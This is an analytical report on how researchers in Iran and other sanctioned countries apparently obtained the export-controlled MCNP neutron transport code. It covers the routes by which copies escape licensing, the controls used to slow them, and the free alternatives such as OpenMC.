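Users of two online forums have asked how researchers could have used MCNP for papers like these, but nobody in either discussion knew. In *How Did University of Tehran Researchers Gain Access to MCNP Software?*, random_soldier asked a physics forum about a paper on neutron moderators, and other users guessed that somebody with a copy of the code had shared or sold it. A similar question on another forum, *What circumstances allow for use of trade secret software*, drew suggestions that a collaborator had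 run the program or that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had helped.

An old version may have been lawful when it arrived. The US Energy Department gave many of its codes to sensitive countries in the 1980s, so a copy of MCNP3 in one of them could have come from the US government. For Iran, this explanation is very hard to defend after 1995, when the United States imposed a comprehensive trade embargo. The version number is therefore often the most useful detail in a paper. The 1997 talk, whose abstract mentions only "MCNP" with no version number, could have used a copy from before the embargo.

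Study abroad makes it harder to distinguish lawful copies from unauthorized ones. Gorwitz's bibliography includes doctoral theses completed between 1980 and 1994 at the University of Birmingham, the University of Arizona and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A student at one of these universities might have used MCNP with permission and then taken a copy home. The copy would then have become unauthorized, because the licence ties the program to a particular employer. A reader could not tell from a paper written years later whether the copy had been obtained this way or stolen.

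Sometimes a colleague abroad ran the program. The 2006 radiotherapy paper is the clearest example, because Nedaie and colleagues thanked a named person who "ran the MCNP-5 simulations in Los Alamos National Laboratory". This fits their report that MCNP5 ran on one machine, MCNPX on a second and the three versions of MCNP4 on a third, because practical constraints kept them from running everything on the same computer. The paper is therefore not evidence that a hospital in Tehran had all five versions of MCNP, though its title alone might suggest that.

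The other four versions may not have been in Iran either. Two of the five authors also listed an address at the Royal Marsden Hospital and Institute of Cancer Research in Britain, an Appendix A country, where a colleague could have held a licence. The paper doesn't identify the location of the other two computers. A 2000 article by Koohi-Fayegh and three colleagues is ambiguous for the same reason. Two of those colleagues, S. Green and M. C. Scott, worked at Birmingham, and Koohi-Fayegh thanked the university for its help during sabbaticals.

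Collaboration of this kind is common enough to take seriously. The Hoover Institution (2025) counted 5,153 publications in 2024 with co-authors in both Iran and the United States, about two and a half times as many as in 2015. The count covers every field, so most of these publications don't involve neutrons. Still, anyone inferring an unauthorized copy should first check the authors' addresses and the acknowledgements.

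A foreign collaborator doesn't guarantee that the use was authorized. The University of Toledo in Ohio fired a professor of radiation oncology in September 2022 for allegedly giving a student in Iran access to MCNP two years earlier. He sued for wrongful termination and discrimination. In his complaint, he did not deny facilitating the access and acknowledged that the student used the code, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Iranian-born academic sues* (2023). A federal judge declined to reinstate him, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Judge won’t reinstate Iranian-born professor* (2024). If the two had published a paper together, readers might have assumed that the American co-author ran the calculations.

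In countries without an embargo, the US government may have approved the export, which officials decide for each applicant. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *MCNP® Online Class Registration* (2021), a sign-up form for a course on the program, has spaces for all the applicant's citizenships, the date of their RSICC licence, and the date on which officials approved or denied the export. An author could settle the matter by mentioning a licence or thanking RSICC, but the lack of such a mention proves little because scientists seldom explain how they acquired their software. An approval is very unlikely to explain a paper written entirely by Iranian citizens in Iran, since RSICC's export agreement prohibits distribution to them.

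International organizations are another possible source. The NEA Data Bank used to supply SCALE, but Iran does not belong to the Nuclear Energy Agency, and no public evidence shows that the Data Bank ever sent MCNP there. An author who got a program from the Data Bank might cite its package number, which would be easy to check.

On the second forum, the person asking said the IAEA had supported the Tehran project. Another user thought this might explain the project's access to MCNP, because the IAEA is an approved destination under Part 810. But the authorization covers the agency's full-time staff, not outside researchers it funds. If IAEA staff had run the calculations, the paper ought to list one of them as an author or acknowledge the agency's computing help as well as its funding.

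It is also possible that nobody used MCNP at all. Gorwitz and colleagues, who know this literature well, describe SRIM as a variant of MCNP, but it is a separate program that calculates how ions slow down in matter. They also call a program named MCPS-Explicit "Iran's own version" of the code, but an Iranian program that applies the Monte Carlo method to neutrons may contain no MCNP code. Even specialists who run MCNP can get its name wrong. Gholamzadeh and colleagues refer to another team's use of "MCNPX6", which has never been the name of a release.

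Technical details help rule out the possibility that a paper names the wrong code. MCNP users write instructions called "cards" and request results as numbered "tallies". Someone who reports using the *F8 tally to record deposited energy, as Nedaie and colleagues did, was almost certainly working with MCNP.

Authors may also compare their work with MCNP results that somebody else produced. *Coupling of Origen2.1 and Top-Mc for the Simulation and Experimental Validation*, by Kiani, Outokesh and colleagues, describes radiation shields for spent fuel casks that were designed with two other programs and checked against experiments and "MCNP simulations". That phrase alone doesn't show who ran the simulations. A description of the MCNP model, or of the computer it ran on, would be better evidence that the researchers had access to the code.

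### The rubber-shielding study

Gholamzadeh and three colleagues tested whether nitrile rubber, a cheap material used for protective gloves and fuel hoses, could plug awkward gaps in the shielding around a reactor. All four work at the Nuclear Science and Technology Research Institute, part of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran. They laid up to six sheets of rubber, each 2 cm thick, over the opening of a neutron beam at a small research reactor in Isfahan and measured the radiation that came through.

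Two sheets cut the count of slow neutrons by about 91%. Faster neutrons were harder to stop, and all six sheets reduced the total neutron dose rate by only 47%, compared with the 63% MCNPX had predicted. The researchers suggested that the measured reduction was smaller because the real stack had gaps between the sheets, whereas the simulated rubber was solid. The rubber blocked almost no gamma rays.

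Few uses of the program are more innocent than this one, but Gorwitz and colleagues included the paper in their survey. The paper is also a good test case because it describes the work in some detail.

The researchers almost certainly used MCNP. They name MCNPX 2.6, cite its manual and mention the DE and DF cards, which convert a flow of particles into a dose. They can't have borrowed the results from an earlier publication, because they simulated their own reactor, beam and rubber sheets, and one stated aim was to test how well MCNPX handles such a problem.

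The copy cannot be a lawful one from before the embargo, because the manual for that version dates from 2008, thirteen years after the embargo began. Employees of Iran's atomic energy organization could not have obtained it through an ordinary RSICC approval. The paper lists no IAEA author and mentions no help from the agency or the NEA Data Bank.

This leaves the possibility that someone abroad helped. All four authors give the same address in Tehran. They thank nobody, but this is weak evidence because the paper has no acknowledgements section. They name the British company that made their neutron dosimeter but give no source for the program. A helper would have had to model an Iranian reactor and simulate the beam with each thickness of rubber without being credited, which is possible but seems unlikely.

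The institute, or one of the researchers, most likely has an unauthorized copy of MCNPX. It is less likely that somebody elsewhere ran the program for them or let them log in to a computer that had it. That would probably have been unauthorized too, since an RSICC licence covers only the licensee's own stated purpose.

Nothing in the paper shows when or how the copy reached Iran. It could have arrived in 2008 or in 2023. Salimi and colleagues had used the same version six years earlier. Iranian laboratories may have passed a single old copy between them, but two laboratories could just as well have obtained version 2.6 separately.

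### Grading the countries

There is strong evidence that researchers in Iran use MCNP and that at least some of their copies are unauthorized. The second conclusion doesn't depend on any single paper. Suppose there are 20 Iranian papers, and each has an 80% chance of a lawful explanation, which is far too high for one like the rubber study. If the papers were independent, the chance that all 20 had a lawful explanation would be 0.8^20, or about 1%.

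But papers from the same laboratory probably rely on the same copy. If the 20 papers came from four laboratories, the chance would be 0.8^4, or 41%, which is too high to support an accusation. With a more realistic 20% for each laboratory, it falls to 0.2^4, or less than 1%. These percentages are only illustrations, but they show why the spread across institutions matters more than the number of papers, and why a few papers like the rubber study, with no foreign authors and a recent enough version, are stronger evidence than a long list of titles.

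The evidence for Syria, Cuba, Pakistan, China and Russia can't be graded as strong, suggestive or absent without a search like the one Gorwitz made for Iran. Syria and Pakistan both have small research reactors of the same Chinese design as the one in Isfahan, so papers about those reactors would be a sensible place to start.

Each country's legal position affects what such a search could establish. Cuba is under embargo, and Syria was until 2025. A paper from either that used a recent version of MCNP and had no foreign authors would be about as strong evidence as the rubber study. Pakistani, Chinese and Russian researchers could have received individual approval, so a paper from one of these countries would only be suggestive unless something else in it pointed to an unauthorized copy.

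Such a search should classify papers by where their authors work, not where the journal is based. Salimi and colleagues published their rubber study in *Nuclear Science and Techniques*, a Chinese journal, so a count by journal would wrongly add it to China's total.

North Korea has no grade either. No North Korean paper naming MCNP has turned up so far, but this means little without a proper search, and even that would cover only part of the country's research. 38 North's *North Korea's Science and Technology Journals* reports that 40 of the country's science and technology journals are available abroad, a fraction of the total. The journal *Atomic Energy* is not among them. Kim Il Sung University used to publish nuclear research in its natural science journal, including a 2011 article on a reactor accident. In 2018 it replaced that journal with six more specialized ones, none of them devoted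 to atomic energy.

Papers written with foreign colleagues may reveal more. 38 North identified several North Korean scientists and engineers through articles they had published with researchers at Chinese universities. Those articles listed affiliations that the North Korean journals had left out. If a North Korean physicist had used MCNP in China, a joint paper might be the only public evidence of it, but it would not show that anyone had taken a copy back to Pyongyang.

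A search for "North Korea" and "MCNP" also finds work by outsiders. In *Estimating Potential Tritium and Plutonium Production*, Park and Glaser (2024) used MCNP6 to model North Korea's new light water reactor from public information. They work at Princeton University, so their paper is evidence that Princeton has MCNP.

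## How copies escape the licence and which controls slow them

The copy of MCNPX used in the Iranian rubber study could have arrived in several ways, and no public document shows which. Audits, court cases and a congressional inquiry describe how other American software got out through open sale, resale by a foreign buyer, an employee or a hacker. Much less is documented about MCNP itself. The clearest case is the University of Toledo's dismissal of a professor who allegedly gave a student in Iran access to the code. Forum users have also suggested that somebody sold or shared a copy, but these are only guesses.

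### Codes that the Energy Department sold

In the 1980s, a foreign country that wanted software from an American weapons laboratory could often buy it. The National Energy Software Center in Illinois, then the Energy Department's outlet for computer codes, charged between $60 and $4,600 per code. Buyers had to agree not to pass a code on without approval. Staff at the centre told GAO that the department had no way to enforce this promise, learn whether a buyer planned to break it, or detect when one had done so.

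GAO closely examined five codes because officials at an intelligence agency said that communist or other sensitive countries had obtained them for their relevance to nuclear weapons research. The five were ALICE, which modelled the decay of materials, and DYNA2D, DYNA3D, NIKE2D and NIKE3D, which calculated how solid parts respond to stress. MCNP was not among them. The codes also had commercial uses, and Livermore, the weapons laboratory in California, had supplied the DYNA codes to about 500 organizations, including carmakers and electric utilities.

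The US government's distributor sold DYNA2D and DYNA3D directly to Pakistan after October 1984. In late 1984 or early 1985, Defense Programs began to review every request from a sensitive country, and Pakistan received no more codes from the distributor. Both sales must therefore have happened in the few months before the review began. By June 1988 the reviewers had refused or were still considering 27 requests for 43 codes, and six of those requests came from countries such as Iraq, Iran and Pakistan.

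The review did not cover codes that laboratory staff sent directly to foreign scientists. Los Alamos recorded only five direct requests of any kind from foreigners between October 1985 and December 1987, one of which led to a computer code going to Poland. GAO did not name the code. After Los Alamos started keeping better records in August 1988, it counted about 400 direct requests a month, so the earlier figure almost certainly reflects poor records.

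GAO's evidence on third countries is weaker than its summary suggests. The abstract states that foreign countries got around American controls, including those on sensitive codes, by obtaining material from other countries that controlled it poorly. The report gives two examples. In one, a Livermore document stated that a program library in Italy routinely distributed codes to other countries, but Defense Programs officials responded that the library received no nuclear-related software. In the other, Japan began to market DYNA3D using pictures and results from Livermore's literature, in a brochure that named a Livermore official to contact. This shows how openly a buyer could ignore the promise not to redistribute, but it doesn't show that a code reached a weapons programme.

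### What the Cox Committee wrote about China

A US House committee led by Representative Christopher Cox later included a form of MCNP among the American codes it believed China had acquired. The codes are a minor part of the committee's declassified report, released in May 1999, which mainly accused China of stealing classified information on seven American thermonuclear warheads. *The Cox Committee Report*, a critique from Stanford University by Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999), names the three codes as MCNPT, DOT 3.5 and NJOYC.

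No public release of MCNP is called MCNPT, which may be a misspelling or a local variant. NJOYC is similarly close to NJOY, a Los Alamos program that prepares nuclear data for codes such as MCNP. The committee thus appears to have meant some version of MCNP, but the name doesn't establish which one. The word "acquired" doesn't show that anybody broke a rule, since China could have obtained a code with permission.

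W. K. H. Panofsky, a physicist and former director of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, wrote the critique's chapter on nuclear weapons. He responded that all three were open reactor engineering codes, available worldwide and of very limited value to a country that already had nuclear weapons. "Available worldwide" overstates access to MCNP today, given the licensing rules. His point about value is more persuasive, because China had tested its first nuclear device in 1964 and had 35 years of its own experience.

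Panofsky objected to the committee's nuclear findings more generally, complaining that it made sweeping accusations without showing what China had learned beyond public information, or how much its own scientists had worked out. US intelligence agencies had concluded that they could not determine how much China owed to espionage, contact with foreign scientists, publications or its own research. The committee took testimony on suspected losses of nuclear weapons information on only two days, in November and December 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions*. John Spratt, one of the committee's Democratic members, said it was "a reach" to claim that stolen secrets had given China design information on a par with America's.

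Despite these criticisms, the committee may still have been right about the codes, since Chinese researchers could easily have had MCNP by 1999. But a brief entry with an unfamiliar name and no explanation of how the code reached China is poor evidence of a theft.

### Software thefts that led to criminal charges

Court cases about other programs give more detail. In July 2006 a software engineer who had given notice at the Palo Verde nuclear power station in Arizona installed the plant's training simulator on his own laptop. The program, a customized version of the commercial product 3KeyMaster, contained drawings of the plant and details of its control rooms. He took it to Iran that August, intending to live there. In October he logged in to the vendor's website from Iran and obtained another registration key by posing as a different Palo Verde employee.

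A jury convicted a former Palo Verde software engineer of unauthorized access to a protected computer, and he pleaded guilty to transporting stolen goods across state lines. A judge sentenced him to 15 months in prison, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Arizona's *Former Palo Verde Software Engineer Sentenced to Federal Prison* (2008). He admitted wanting the software for future work in the nuclear industry.

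That motive could easily apply to MCNP. Someone who has spent years learning a program has a good reason to take it to the next job, even with no interest in weapons and no orders from a foreign government. An MCNP licence ends when the licensee leaves the employer, so an engineer who kept the code would have an unauthorized copy from that point, even before leaving the country.

Hackers can steal software without help from a licence holder. In July 2017, American prosecutors unsealed an indictment of two Iranian men over PRODAS, a program for designing projectiles and analysing their flight. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Iranian Nationals Charged in Hacking of Vermont Software Company*, one of the men, a businessman, chose the software he wanted, and the other broke into companies' networks to get it. The hacker allegedly broke into PRODAS's developer in October 2012,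 and the businessman then advertised the program to his Iranian clients. Prosecutors alleged that his customers for stolen software included universities and military and government bodies. These are allegations in an indictment, not court findings.

A third man pleaded guilty to related conduct. He had provided servers in Canada and the Netherlands for the intrusions, according to the news report *Iranian duo charged with hacking US missile simulation software biz*. *Two Iranians charged in US over hacking defense materials* (2017) reports that he had returned to Iran in a prisoner swap before prosecutors unsealed the indictment.

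PRODAS had stronger protection than a promise not to copy it. It typically sold for $40,000 to $800,000, and customers downloaded a locked version that they could open only with a code from a hardware key, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Two Iranians Charged with Hacking US Defense Technology Maker*. Prosecutors alleged that the hacker's job included defeating such protection. If so, the lock probably delayed the thieves but didn't stop them.

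The case makes it more believable that an Iranian university could have bought MCNP from a dealer, as some forum users guessed. Prosecutors alleged that a business sold restricted American software to that kind of customer for several years. But the Justice Department's announcement doesn't mention MCNP, and a dealer in engineering software may not have had it.

Employees of a software supplier can also send its software to the wrong customer. An employee of the Universities Space Research Association, an American contractor, exported aeronautics software developed by the US Army to a Chinese university on the Commerce Department's list of restricted organizations. He was sentenced to 20 months in prison, according to Baker Botts' *Justice Department Declines Prosecution of U.S. Contractor for Export Control Violations*.

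The association itself reported the violation and helped prosecutors, who declined to charge it. It also repaid the Treasury for $161,000 in sales that the employee had embezzled, according to Export Compliance Daily's *DOJ Declines to Prosecute Contractor After Employee Illegally Exported Software to China* (2025). In principle, an employee of any distributor, including RSICC, could export software illegally, and checking customers does not remove that risk.

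### No known prosecution over MCNP

No prosecution over an unauthorized copy of MCNP has come to light, but that is weak evidence about how often people copy it. The U.S. Department of Justice describes its list of export cases as a selection, and a case about MCNP might not be charged as an export case. The Palo Verde engineer took nuclear software to Iran, but his two convictions were for computer access and stolen goods offences.

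The same list includes a case under the Atomic Energy Act, the law behind Part 810. In January 2017 a naturalized American citizen pleaded guilty in Tennessee to conspiring to take part in producing or developing special nuclear material abroad without the Energy Department's authorization. The case involved China's nuclear industry, not a computer code, but it shows that prosecutors will bring charges over unauthorized nuclear assistance to other countries.

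An MCNP case might never reach court for ordinary reasons. The person using the copy may be in Iran, where American police can't make an arrest. An employer may dismiss the person who shared it, as the University of Toledo did, and prosecutors may decide that a student's shielding calculation isn't worth a trial. RSICC's records list who received the program, but a prosecutor would also have to prove which recipient passed it on.

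### Why thousands of copies are hard to contain

Copies can leak from within the United States as well as from abroad. RSICC has distributed about 23,000 copies since 2010. If each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching a barred country without authorization, the chance of at least one leak would be about 90%. At 1 in 33,000, it would still be about 50%.

These numbers are illustrative, not an estimate. The table compares the full 23,000 copies with 3,000, about the number RSICC distributed in fiscal year 2024.

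| Assumed chance that a copy leaks | Chance of at least one leak from 3,000 copies | Chance of at least one leak from 23,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | Over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | 90% |
| 1 in 33,000 | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | 21% |

A new version starts with few copies in circulation, so it could stay contained for a few years even if all earlier versions have leaked.

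Copies don't leak independently. Fifty users at one university may share a server, an administrator and the same careless habits. Leaks therefore come in bunches, which makes it less likely, for a given average leak rate, that anything leaks at all.

Deliberate theft has the opposite effect. The calculation treats leaks as accidents, but a hacker looking for MCNP can try one holder after another and needs only one with poor security. Adding a careful laboratory to the list of users hardly helps such a hacker, but adding a careless one might be enough, so average security could be a poor guide to the risk.

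### Screening applicants and withholding source code

Reviewing applications has the best record of any control here. Pakistan got codes from the software centre before Defense Programs began reviewing requests from sensitive countries, and got none from it afterwards. RSICC now screens every applicant for MCNP and will not send a package to a different country from the applicant's organization, which makes it harder for a buyer to have a copy sent to an address abroad. Screening can't stop an approved user from sharing the program later or a hacker from stealing it.

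Supplying only the executable limits what can leak, though it does not make a leak less likely. RSICC offered MCNP6.1 in two packages, one with source code and one without, according to RSICC's *MCNP6.1/MCNP5/MCNPX*. Suppose one copy in ten included the source code. With the same 1 in 10,000 leak rate, the chance that at least one of the 23,000 copies would leak would still be 90%, but the chance that the source code would leak would be only about 21%.

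The benefit of withholding source code would disappear after a single leak, since the recipient could copy the code too. The source code of an older version may already have leaked, if the Iranian researchers who reportedly used a modified MCNPX really had changed the program. Withholding source code is therefore most useful for new versions. Most users would lose little, because someone who only wants to calculate the thickness of a wall doesn't need to edit the program.

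### Policing copies after delivery

RSICC's demand for proof of disposal targets people who keep the program after changing jobs, as the Palo Verde engineer kept the simulator. It would probably not have caught him. Someone who has left for Iran with a working copy has no reason to apply for another, so RSICC would never ask for proof.

The proof of destruction is also weak. A photograph of a broken DVD shows only that one disc was destroyed, and the customer could have copied its contents first. RSICC now delivers most software by download, so many future customers will have no disc to break and can offer only a signed statement. The statement still has some value, because signing it might prompt an honest but forgetful person to check an old laptop for copies.

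Shared computers need different rules because one installation may serve dozens of people. RSICC licenses administrators and collects a list of users each year. It advises operators to use safeguards such as multi-factor authentication. Operators must make sure that the program does not leave on discarded disks, and they may not install it in a country outside Appendix A. People licensed only as administrators may not use the program for calculations.

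These rules should reduce leaks through lost disks, curious administrators and users with the wrong version. They do less about a licensee who knowingly lets someone else use their account, because the operator's annual list would show only the licensee's name. RSICC's guidance relies on operators to keep accurate records and mentions no inspections. Occasional checks of login records might catch an account used from Tehran, though a user could disguise the location.

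RSICC's guidance does not describe how RSICC responds if a copy appears online despite the ban on posting. Removing a posted copy would make it harder for casual users to find but wouldn't affect people who had already downloaded it.

Requiring online registration, as the Palo Verde simulator did, could make a stolen copy less useful. The engineer had to contact the vendor again from Iran, and investigators later knew the date he did so. No such requirement for MCNP appears in RSICC's rules. Adding one might be awkward because some laboratories run sensitive calculations on offline computers. The PRODAS charges suggest that a skilled thief could remove the check, but it would still hinder a student with a borrowed copy.

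Prison sentences may deter people who live in the United States or want to return, but they are a weaker threat to someone who has moved to Iran for good or has never left it.

Panofsky, writing about the security of nuclear secrets at the weapons laboratories, argued that barriers can remove opportunities to leak information but can't stop a trusted person who is determined to pass it on. He noted that expert panels had consistently recommended strict protection for the most sensitive information instead of loose restrictions on large amounts of it. Applied to MCNP, the same reasoning would favour closely guarding the source code and newest versions and spending less effort on executables that have circulated for twenty years.

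### Running MCNP on RSICC's own server

Hosted access addresses more routes than any other control because the user has no copy to take to a new job, lose on an old disk or send to a friend. RSICC opened its server for this purpose in April 2014, and the server had 80 users about a year later, according to FedScoop. Valentine, RSICC's director, said officials were enthusiastic because the server could prevent diversion of the codes while letting more people use them for nuclear safety.

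The server has no connection to Oak Ridge's ordinary computer systems and accepts only plain text files. It holds executables but no source code. Valentine said that RSICC had also taken steps to make the executables useless on any other computer, in case somebody broke in. That is better protection than an ordinary licensed copy has, but this is Valentine's own description, not the result of an independent test.

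RSICC also keeps a copy of all user inputs and outputs. Valentine thought nobody would want to do illicit work where officials could easily review it. He is probably right about anyone knowingly working for a weapons programme. The deterrent would be weaker for a researcher given one innocent-looking part of a larger problem, and a reviewer might see nothing wrong with that part either.

Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, told FedScoop that the less available the code was, the better, and that he doubted there was enough demand to justify giving more people access. He said MCNP was "not a complete nuclear weapon design tool", but that some of its calculations could inform or support weapon design. He did not think letting graduate students experiment with advanced reactor designs was a good enough reason to grant access.

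Lyman's objection points to a real limit of hosting, which keeps the program in Tennessee but lets users take their results and experience anywhere. Hosting therefore improves security when the user would otherwise have received a licensed copy, but it gives users whom RSICC would have refused an ability they would not have had. Valentine said that some users were in that position.

The benefits are also clearer for some users than for others. Before 2014, people working on ITER had to send their jobs to Oak Ridge, where someone else ran them on an old server, and a mistake in the input could take a long time to fix. On the new server they could see errors quickly and try again. Two Russians were using the new server in a project with the Energy Department to study radiation doses around Chernobyl. Lyman's complaint about graduate students would not apply to that project, which had an obvious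 connection to health.

In 2015 the server was open mainly to citizens of countries such as Russia, India and China who worked at American laboratories, universities or companies, along with some people in international collaborations. A physicist at an institute in Isfahan could not use it and would still have the same reason to look for an unauthorized copy. Even if RSICC gave that physicist access, a laboratory that wanted to hide its work would prefer a program that did not send that work to the US government.

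Hosting could prevent more leaks if RSICC also moved some of its ordinary foreign users to the server. These users now receive their own copies, which number in the thousands. But the machine that FedScoop described could handle only 100 to 200 people at once, so RSICC would need much more computing power. Companies might also object to leaving their reactor designs on a government computer. A reasonable compromise would be to host new versions for short projects and student courses, where people need the program for a few months and may forget to delete it.

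### Licence checks by journals

A journal could ask authors to show a licence before publishing results from MCNP, but it is unclear whether any does. The Iranian rubber study gives the program's name and version but not where the authors obtained it, so the journal evidently did not require them to state this in print.

Such a check would make an unauthorized copy less useful to academics, who need publications for their careers. It would not block any of the routes by which copies travel, or affect a weapons programme that never intended to publish. Editors would also have trouble applying it. If a paper has six authors, perhaps only one ran the program and needed a licence. Journals outside the United States might see no reason to enforce American export rules.

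Authors could get around the check by calling MCNP "a Monte Carlo code" and leaving out the version number. That would make the work harder for other scientists to reproduce, and analysts such as Gorwitz would lose much of the evidence that MCNP is in Iran.

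## What an unlicensed user lacks and what can replace MCNP

An Iranian laboratory with an unauthorized copy of MCNPX can run it as often as it likes. The export control still puts that laboratory at a disadvantage if licensed users get useful things that don't come with the copy and no other program would work as well.

### What comes with a licence

According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the MCNP6 package contains executables, a manual, release notes, test problems, utility programs and many nuclear data libraries. Licensees can also request each new version and apply for classes. Much of this is public or comes with the program.

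| What a licensed user gets | Position of someone with an unauthorized copy |
|---|---|
| Manuals, beginners' guides, release notes | Public |
| Nuclear data | Mostly public |
| Test problems | Copied along with the program; many of the results are public |
| Corrections | Descriptions are public; the corrected program is withheld |
| New versions | Withheld until somebody leaks one |
| Source code | Withheld, unless the leaked copy included it |
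| Classes and help from the developers | Withheld |

An engineer in Iran can read much the same MCNP instructions as one in the United States, because Los Alamos National Laboratory's public *Reference Collection* lists 1,195 documents, most with a PDF to download. They include manuals, workshop notes and talks from five annual user symposiums, and cover versions up to MCNP6.3.1.

Classes are harder to replace, because Los Alamos asks applicants about their licence and export approval. But Iranians have used MCNP since at least 1997 and can teach each other. Feghhi's undated slides, *An Introduction to MCNP*, cover what the program does and how to write its input. The name S. A. H. Feghhi also appears on a 2020 paper, cited by Gorwitz and colleagues, about the Isfahan research reactor.

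Nuclear data is not much of a barrier either, because Los Alamos distributes the standard tables through its website. The United States, Europe, Japan, Russia and China have all compiled libraries of evaluated data, which must be processed into a form that MCNP can read. The 2021 Islamic Azad University software combined MCNPX with NJOY, the Los Alamos program that does this processing, so at least one Iranian researcher seems to have known how to do it.

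New data can also improve an old program. In 2012 Los Alamos issued a memo on new photon data for "all versions of MCNP5", at least eight years after MCNP5 came out. A laboratory with an early copy could have used the new data without obtaining a newer version.

Users also need evidence that the program gives the right answers. The test problems that come with MCNP show whether a copy works as its developers intended, but a laboratory still has to check its model of its own reactor. *Benchmark MCNP computer code simulation results against experimental data of neutron flux* (Zamani and Shayesteh, 2024) reports such a check at the Tehran Research Reactor. It compares MCNPX results with the number and energies of neutrons in the reactor's beam, worked out from the radioactivity the beam produced in samples. A licensed user would have needed to do the same check, because Los Alamos could not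 have supplied it.

Corrections are harder for an unlicensed user to get. RSICC's *MCNP6.3*, the catalogue entry for that version, refers users to the release notes and a web page for known faults, and the *Reference Collection* includes a 2013 report that MCNP6.1 underestimates its uncertainty in some fuel calculations. Someone with an unauthorized copy can read about a fault and try to avoid it, but can't request the corrected program.

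Los Alamos has sometimes kept new features from ordinary licensees too. INIS's *MCNP4C2, Coupled Neutron, Electron Gamma 3-D Time-Dependent Monte Carlo Transport Calculations* (2002) describes an interim release that went only to criticality safety specialists and workshop attendees. It added the ability to simulate nuclear reactions caused by photons. An Iranian user of MCNP4C in 2004 lacked this feature, as did many lawful users.

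Source code matters most to people who want to change what the program does. A clear example is the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics in Beijing, part of the organization that designs China's nuclear weapons. *Study on Monte Carlo Particle Transport Method and Application* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites the institute's 2003 and 2006 papers on adapting MCNP to run on many processors, and a 2013 paper on extending the range of shapes it could model. The work on processors would have required the source code, which the institute may have had with American permission.

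### How old the Iranian copies are

The control also appears to leave Iranian users with old versions. The 2018 and 2024 rubber-shielding studies used MCNPX 2.6. Three other papers used MCNPX 2.7.0, which Zamani and Shayesteh date to 2011: their own, the 2019 conference paper on a mock-up of a reactor core, and *Simulation and investigation of neutronic parameters of Tehran research reactor core* (2023).

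| Year of paper | Subject | Version used | Newest release by that year | Years between the two releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Rubber shielding | MCNPX 2.6 (2008) | MCNP6.2 (2018) | 10 |
| 2019 | Mock-up of a reactor core | MCNPX 2.7.0 (2011) | MCNP6.2 (2018) | 7 |
| 2023 | Tehran reactor core | MCNPX 2.7.0 (2011) | MCNP6.3 (2023) | 12 |
| 2024 | Tehran reactor neutron beam | MCNPX 2.7.0 (2011) | MCNP6.3 (2023) | 12 |
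| 2024 | Rubber shielding | MCNPX 2.6 (2008) | MCNP6.3 (2023) | 15 |

The median gap is 12 years, but researchers may finish their calculations long before a paper appears. The 2023 paper has "2021" in its identifier, so researchers may have submitted it before MCNP6.3 came out. The work for the 2018 paper may predate MCNP6.2. If both are true, those two gaps fall to seven and six years, and the median falls to seven.

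Five papers are too few to represent Iranian research, and they may not be independent. The 2019 and 2023 papers both paired MCNPX 2.7.0 with the same version of a Chinese program, SuperMC, so they may come from the same group or have used the same copy of MCNPX.

The gap also can't be attributed to export controls without knowing what licensed users do, and they keep old versions too. A laboratory that has spent years checking its models against one version has a reason to stay with it. RSICC's package for MCNP6.1 included MCNP5 and MCNPX, so users with the newer code could keep running the older ones. An Iranian laboratory could conceivably have the whole package and prefer MCNPX.

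A fair test would count how many 2024 papers on similar subjects used MCNPX in Britain or Germany, where researchers can get MCNP by the ordinary route. Nobody appears to have done this. If half of those papers used MCNPX, the Iranian lag would look much less like an effect of the controls.

An old version may be good enough. In the 2024 study, a newer version would also have overestimated the rubber's shielding if the researchers had still ignored the gaps between the sheets.

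Later versions add the ability to model complicated objects as a mesh of small irregular pieces. Los Alamos has also developed a companion tool, Whisper, that helps analysts decide how far below 1 they must keep k when they store or handle fissile material. Lacking Whisper would matter more to people trying to prevent accidents than to people calculating the thickness of a shield.

### Free programs that do similar work

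Anyone can download the open-source program OpenMC. In *Retrospect and outlook of Monte Carlo simulated methods for transport problems*, Deng (2022) reports that it can calculate criticality, shielding and the changes in fuel as it burns. Deng adds that it runs faster than MCNP, partly because it looks up nuclear data more efficiently, and that users around the world have helped find its bugs. Deng leads work on a rival Chinese code, so has no obvious reason to exaggerate the strengths of an American one.

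At the time of Deng's review, OpenMC tracked only neutrons and photons, while MCNP6 could track 37 kinds of particle. The difference wouldn't matter for most reactor calculations, but it would matter to the Tehran medical physicists who simulated electron beams. They could instead use Geant4, another open-source program, which Deng describes as particularly strong for charged particles.

OpenMC can model the kind of reactor Iran has in Isfahan. In *Development and Validation of OpenMC Model for Criticality Safety Analysis*, Asuku, Simon and colleagues used it to model a Nigerian research reactor of the same Chinese design. They also mention that the International Atomic Energy Agency supports collaboration on open-source simulation tools for research, education and training. A scientist who can't get MCNP therefore has a lawful alternative and some international help in using it.

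Iranian researchers know about these programs. *Geant4 extension for neutronic calculation of nuclear reactor core* (Hashemi Jozani, 2023) describes work at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran that extended Geant4 to calculate k and the neutron distribution in a reactor. The paper lists OpenMC among the codes that can already do this. Gorwitz and colleagues also cite a 2021 Iranian study that used Geant4 with measurements of a laboratory neutron source.

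Even so, other Iranian researchers were still using MCNPX in 2024, probably partly out of habit. A group that has built a detailed MCNP model of its reactor would have to convert and recheck it to switch codes, and supervisors tend to teach the program they know.

A free replacement doesn't entirely remove the demand for unauthorized copies of MCNP, partly because of its reputation. Deng calls it one of the most accurate codes and writes that developers of later programs use it to check their own results. Someone who writes or adopts another code may therefore still want MCNP for comparison.

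Other suppliers' programs include Serpent from Finland, TRIPOLI from France and MVP from Japan. An unlicensed user can't rely on these as much as on OpenMC, because their owners can restrict them, as the Energy Department did with SCALE. Copies of OpenMC that people have already downloaded would be much harder to withdraw.

### China's codes

China now has several general-purpose transport codes of its own. Tsinghua University began developing RMC in 2000. The nuclear weapons organization's software centre released JMCT in 2013, and Xi'an Jiaotong University has a code called NECP-MCX. SuperMC, the program in the Iranian papers, is also Chinese.

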